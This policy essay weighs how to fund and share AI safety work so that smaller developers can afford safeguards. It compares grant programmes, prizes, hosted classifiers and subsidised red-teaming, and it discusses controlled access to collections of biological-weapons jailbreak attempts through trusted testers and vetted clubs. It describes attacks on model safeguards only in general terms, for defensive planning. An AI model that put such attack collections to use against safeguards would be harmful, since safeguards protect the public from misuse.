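Whether publishing a collection of attacks does more good than harm depends on who is vulnerable. Suppose a leader faces 10,000 serious attack attempts a year, of which 10 succeed, while ten entrants each face 100, of which 10 succeed. Publishing the collection helps the entrants halve the successful attacks on them from 100 to 50 in total, but it also helps attackers, who now succeed against the leader 15 times instead of 10. Total successful attacks fall from 110 to 65, so publication looks like a good idea.

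Suppose the leader's model is so much more capable that a successful attack on it does 20 times as much harm as one on an entrant's model. If a successful attack on an entrant counts as one unit of harm, publication raises the total from 300 to 350. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the same collection might be safe to publish when the potential harm is insults and unsafe when it is weapons.

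Publishing safety work can also speed up capabilities, as happened with RLHF. A probe that detects dangerous questions has little use beyond safety, but an automated research system that finds better training methods could be used for other goals. A funder who wants to lower safety costs can reduce this risk by choosing work like the probe.

### When is a smaller gap worth paying for?

Helping entrants is easiest to defend when they stay some way behind the leaders. Helping a developer near the frontier risks adding to the race, which is a reason to attach conditions and to offer help such as tests and safeguards instead of money.

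Some safety research would be useful even if it did not help entrants. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace frontier AI. Such tools might let countries or companies check that others are keeping an agreement. No single developer could earn much from them, and everybody would benefit, so they are closer to a public good than most safety techniques. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research alone can leave firms racing, which makes these tools more valuable.

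### Who pays for safety research now

| Programme | Money | Who can get it | Is cheaper safety a stated aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | Over £27 million | Researchers in several disciplines, £50,000 to £1 million each | No |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Universities and non-profits worldwide | No |
| AI Safety Fund (industry and charities) | Over $10 million | Independent researchers chosen from proposals | No, though some projects could have that effect |
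| Coefficient Giving's call for technical research | About $40 million, possibly more | Rolling applications | No |
| Foresight Institute's hubs | Not stated | Projects that work in person in San Francisco or Berlin | No, but the aim is to decentralise AI |

The Alignment Project is the largest government-led fund in the table. It started in 2025, and its backers include the British, Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and four large companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The fund also offers researchers cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and advice from the UK AI Security Institute's staff, according to the institute's page *The Alignment Project*.

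The project aims either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt or to design systems that don't attempt them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. A cheaper safeguard could help with the first goal, but neither goal is about cost. The project also brings in private investors to back commercial alignment products, which could produce suppliers that sell safeguards to entrants, although investor-backed start-ups will want to charge for them.

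The sum is small by the industry's standards. At recent exchange rates, Anthropic earned more than £27 million every five hours in the third quarter of 2026. The British government announced a second round for summer 2026, but the institute later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

In October, Britain promised the institute another £120 million and set aside £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also pledged the lab up to £200 million in computing, model credits, access and technical support, according to a government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. If the companies have spare computing power, the credits cost them less than face value, so the £200 million overstates what they are giving up. The lab is meant to detect outbreaks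 and speed up vaccines, and its published tasks do not include helping small developers test their safeguards.

The British institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American equivalent gets $10 million a year, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. The European Union's AI Act instead imposes duties on developers, which create demand for cheap safety techniques without paying anyone to invent them.

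The AI Safety Fund's money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the industry non-profit Frontier Model Forum, and from charities and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Its second round gave 11 projects more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025). The project most likely to cut costs is Faculty AI's automated red-teaming for biological risks. Most of the others study or measure risks, for example by comparing how people perform cybersecurity tasks with and without AI. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

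Charities are less tied to one government's priorities. The grants database Granted AI lists a call by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, for research on aligning, understanding and controlling models. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered grants, office space and computing until the end of October 2026 because the institute fears that AI is concentrating talent and computing power. Of these programmes, it comes closest to treating the gap between incumbents and entrants as a problem. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million, mainly for governance work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

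Charitable money is not always independent of the leading firms. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports, runs on a $36 million grant, and that the next wave of funding depended on AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so. If its shareholders become the main donors to safety research, the field will have more money when the incumbents do well, and its researchers may hesitate to recommend policies that would hurt those firms.

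### Ways to spend the money

| Option | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open grants | Exploratory work with uncertain results | Funders pay for failures, and often stop before anyone maintains the tool |
| Prizes | Problems with a clear score | Teams need their own money to compete |
| Shared hosted safeguards | Firms with few engineers | Running costs and reliance on one supplier |
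| Subsidised testing | Small developers that need to prove a safeguard works | May bring more firms into a dangerous race |
| Licensing duties on leaders | Techniques that one firm already has | Leaders may give up the licence but keep the know-how |
| Sharing among vetted members | Dangerous information | Members may shut out competitors |

Open grants suit the work that Trout describes, because nobody can say in advance what a useful result would look like. Funders could lower costs for entrants by requiring grantees to release working code for at least one open model and to set aside part of the grant for upkeep. The Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, which makes even a generous grant hard for a small group without savings to take on.

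Prizes pay only for success, but they aren't necessarily cheaper than grants. If ten equally good teams would each have to spend $1 million to compete, the prize must be at least $10 million for them to expect to break even, and ten grants would cost the same. Unlike a grant-maker, though, the organiser doesn't have to pick the right team in advance. Automated research makes prizes more attractive, since AI agents are cheap and do best with a clear score. However, the judges must keep the test attacks secret, or teams will design their safeguards around them.

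Hosted safeguards would also let entrants benefit from what the supplier learns from attacks on other firms. A supplier that guarded ten firms the size of the entrant in the earlier example would see about 1,000 serious attack queries a year, compared with about 100 for one firm, and could update the classifier for all ten. But the firms would have to send their customers' conversations to the supplier, which some hospitals and banks wouldn't allow, and a fault in the shared classifier would affect every firm at once.

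Subsidised testing would lower a fixed cost that weighs heavily on small firms. By the earlier estimate, a large round of red-teaming costs $100,000 to $780,000, so a $10 million fund, the size of the AI Safety Fund, could pay for between 12 and 100 rounds. The fund could require developers to publish their results, so that customers could compare a small firm's safeguard with a famous one's.

A licensing duty would require a leader to let rivals use its safety techniques at a reasonable price. Setting that price could be hard, as the Indian dispute over the price of CFC-substitute technology shows. The duty probably would not much discourage research that saves the leader billions of dollars a year. It would do more harm to a start-up whose only product is a safeguard, so the rule should exempt small firms.

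Another kind of duty would require leaders to do more public research. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the AI Futures Project has proposed that developers devote a minimum share of their computing to transparent safety research. The paper examines whether to take this computing from customers or from capability research. Capability research is the better source if customers would suffer quickly from cuts, or if losing computing would slow that research only a little. If safety research can make much of its progress without extra computing, slowing capability research also gives it more time to do so.

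A rule requiring every firm to devote a minimum share of its computing to safety research would take the same percentage from large and small firms. The leaders would do most of the research because they have far more computing, and entrants could read the results. But the rule would only increase safety research at firms below the minimum.

Trout proposes requiring leading developers to insure themselves against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own. Because the insurer would pay for an accident at any member, it would gain from research that made all of them safer, and spillovers between members would no longer discourage that research. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the article. He admits that insurers wouldn't pay for speculative techniques unrelated to their customers' present products. His mutual would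 cover only a few major developers, so the research would reach entrants only if the members chose to publish it or a law required them to.

### Biological attack data

A collection of attempts to get help with biological weapons is the hardest information to share. An entrant needs it to check whether a safeguard works, but publishing it would show attackers which questions to ask and which tricks have worked.

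The Frontier Model Forum already uses several levels of access for related material. Its fund paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions on practical laboratory problems that the non-profit SecureBio developed. The test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (2025). The fund also paid for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which the Forum was withholding at the time pending a review of whether they would help attackers.

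The Frontier Model Forum shares actual attacks only among its members. Under a March 2025 agreement, members exchange information on weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop test data on biological questions that can serve both medicine and weapons, according to its *Progress Update* (2026). It planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. That would help the entrants closest to the leaders but leave out smaller ones.

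Excluding a small developer from safety research does less harm if its model has too little biological knowledge to be dangerous. It does more harm if the developer has fine-tuned a strong open model, which may be dangerous however small the company is. Sharing the research can't protect the public when an equally capable open model is available without safeguards, because an attacker would use that model instead. Sharing helps most with closed or hosted models whose operators run a safeguard.

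A trusted tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could meet much of the need without releasing the data. It could hold the collection of attack prompts and run them against an entrant's classifier. If 50 of 1,000 attacks got through, the entrant would know its miss rate on attacks of that kind was probably between 3.6 and 6.4 percent. The tester could also describe the types of attack that worked without revealing the prompts.

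The developer would have to hand over its classifier or let the tester run the whole system on a secure machine, because attacks sent to the developer's own servers would appear in its logs. The tester would also need to limit repeat tests. Otherwise, the developer could raise its score by repeatedly adjusting its classifier to fit the test.

### Criteria for membership

Some firms would still need the data itself, for example to train a classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's membership rules are a useful starting point for deciding who should get it, although the Forum wrote them for an industry association, not a library of attacks. According to its *Membership* page, a firm must provide evidence that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. Members must also publish their safety guidelines, have a review process that can delay a launch, support outside research, and promise three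 years of financial support.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so some of their developers would probably qualify. But the standard rises as the leading models improve, so a developer two years behind could have a model that is more dangerous than any that existed when the Forum began but still doesn't meet the definition.

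| Forum criterion | Possible criterion for sharing attack data |
|---|---|
| A model that beats every model widely deployed for a year | A model that passes a fixed threshold on a test of dangerous biological knowledge |
| Ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale | Ability to protect the data, or willingness to use it only on the tester's machines |
| Published guidelines and a review process that can delay a launch | The same, in a short form that a small firm can complete |
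| Financial support for three years | A fee that grows with revenue, with no charge for the smallest firms |

Members should also promise to use the data only for safeguards, limit access to named and vetted employees, and report attacks they find. A small firm would contribute few attacks, so the club should not demand equal exchange. Operators that host open-weight models should be able to join too, because they decide whether a classifier runs beside the model.

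The leading developers should not decide alone who gets in, since they would be judging their future competitors. An independent panel could decide within a fixed time, give reasons, and hear appeals. The Forum has used a similar panel for an experiment on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, in which outside experts in biosafety and national security review the results before publication. It could let the same kind of panel decide on admission.

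Chinese developers are the hardest applicants to accommodate. Z.ai has a strong model and has helped write a safety framework, but an American company may not want, or be legally able, to send it biological attack data. Testing Z.ai's models without giving it the data is more realistic. The Astralis Foundation suggests that middle powers could act as independent evaluators, and an institute in a country without a leading developer might be acceptable to both sides. Z.ai would still have to trust that institute with its system, although it has less to hide than a closed developer because it publishes its weights.
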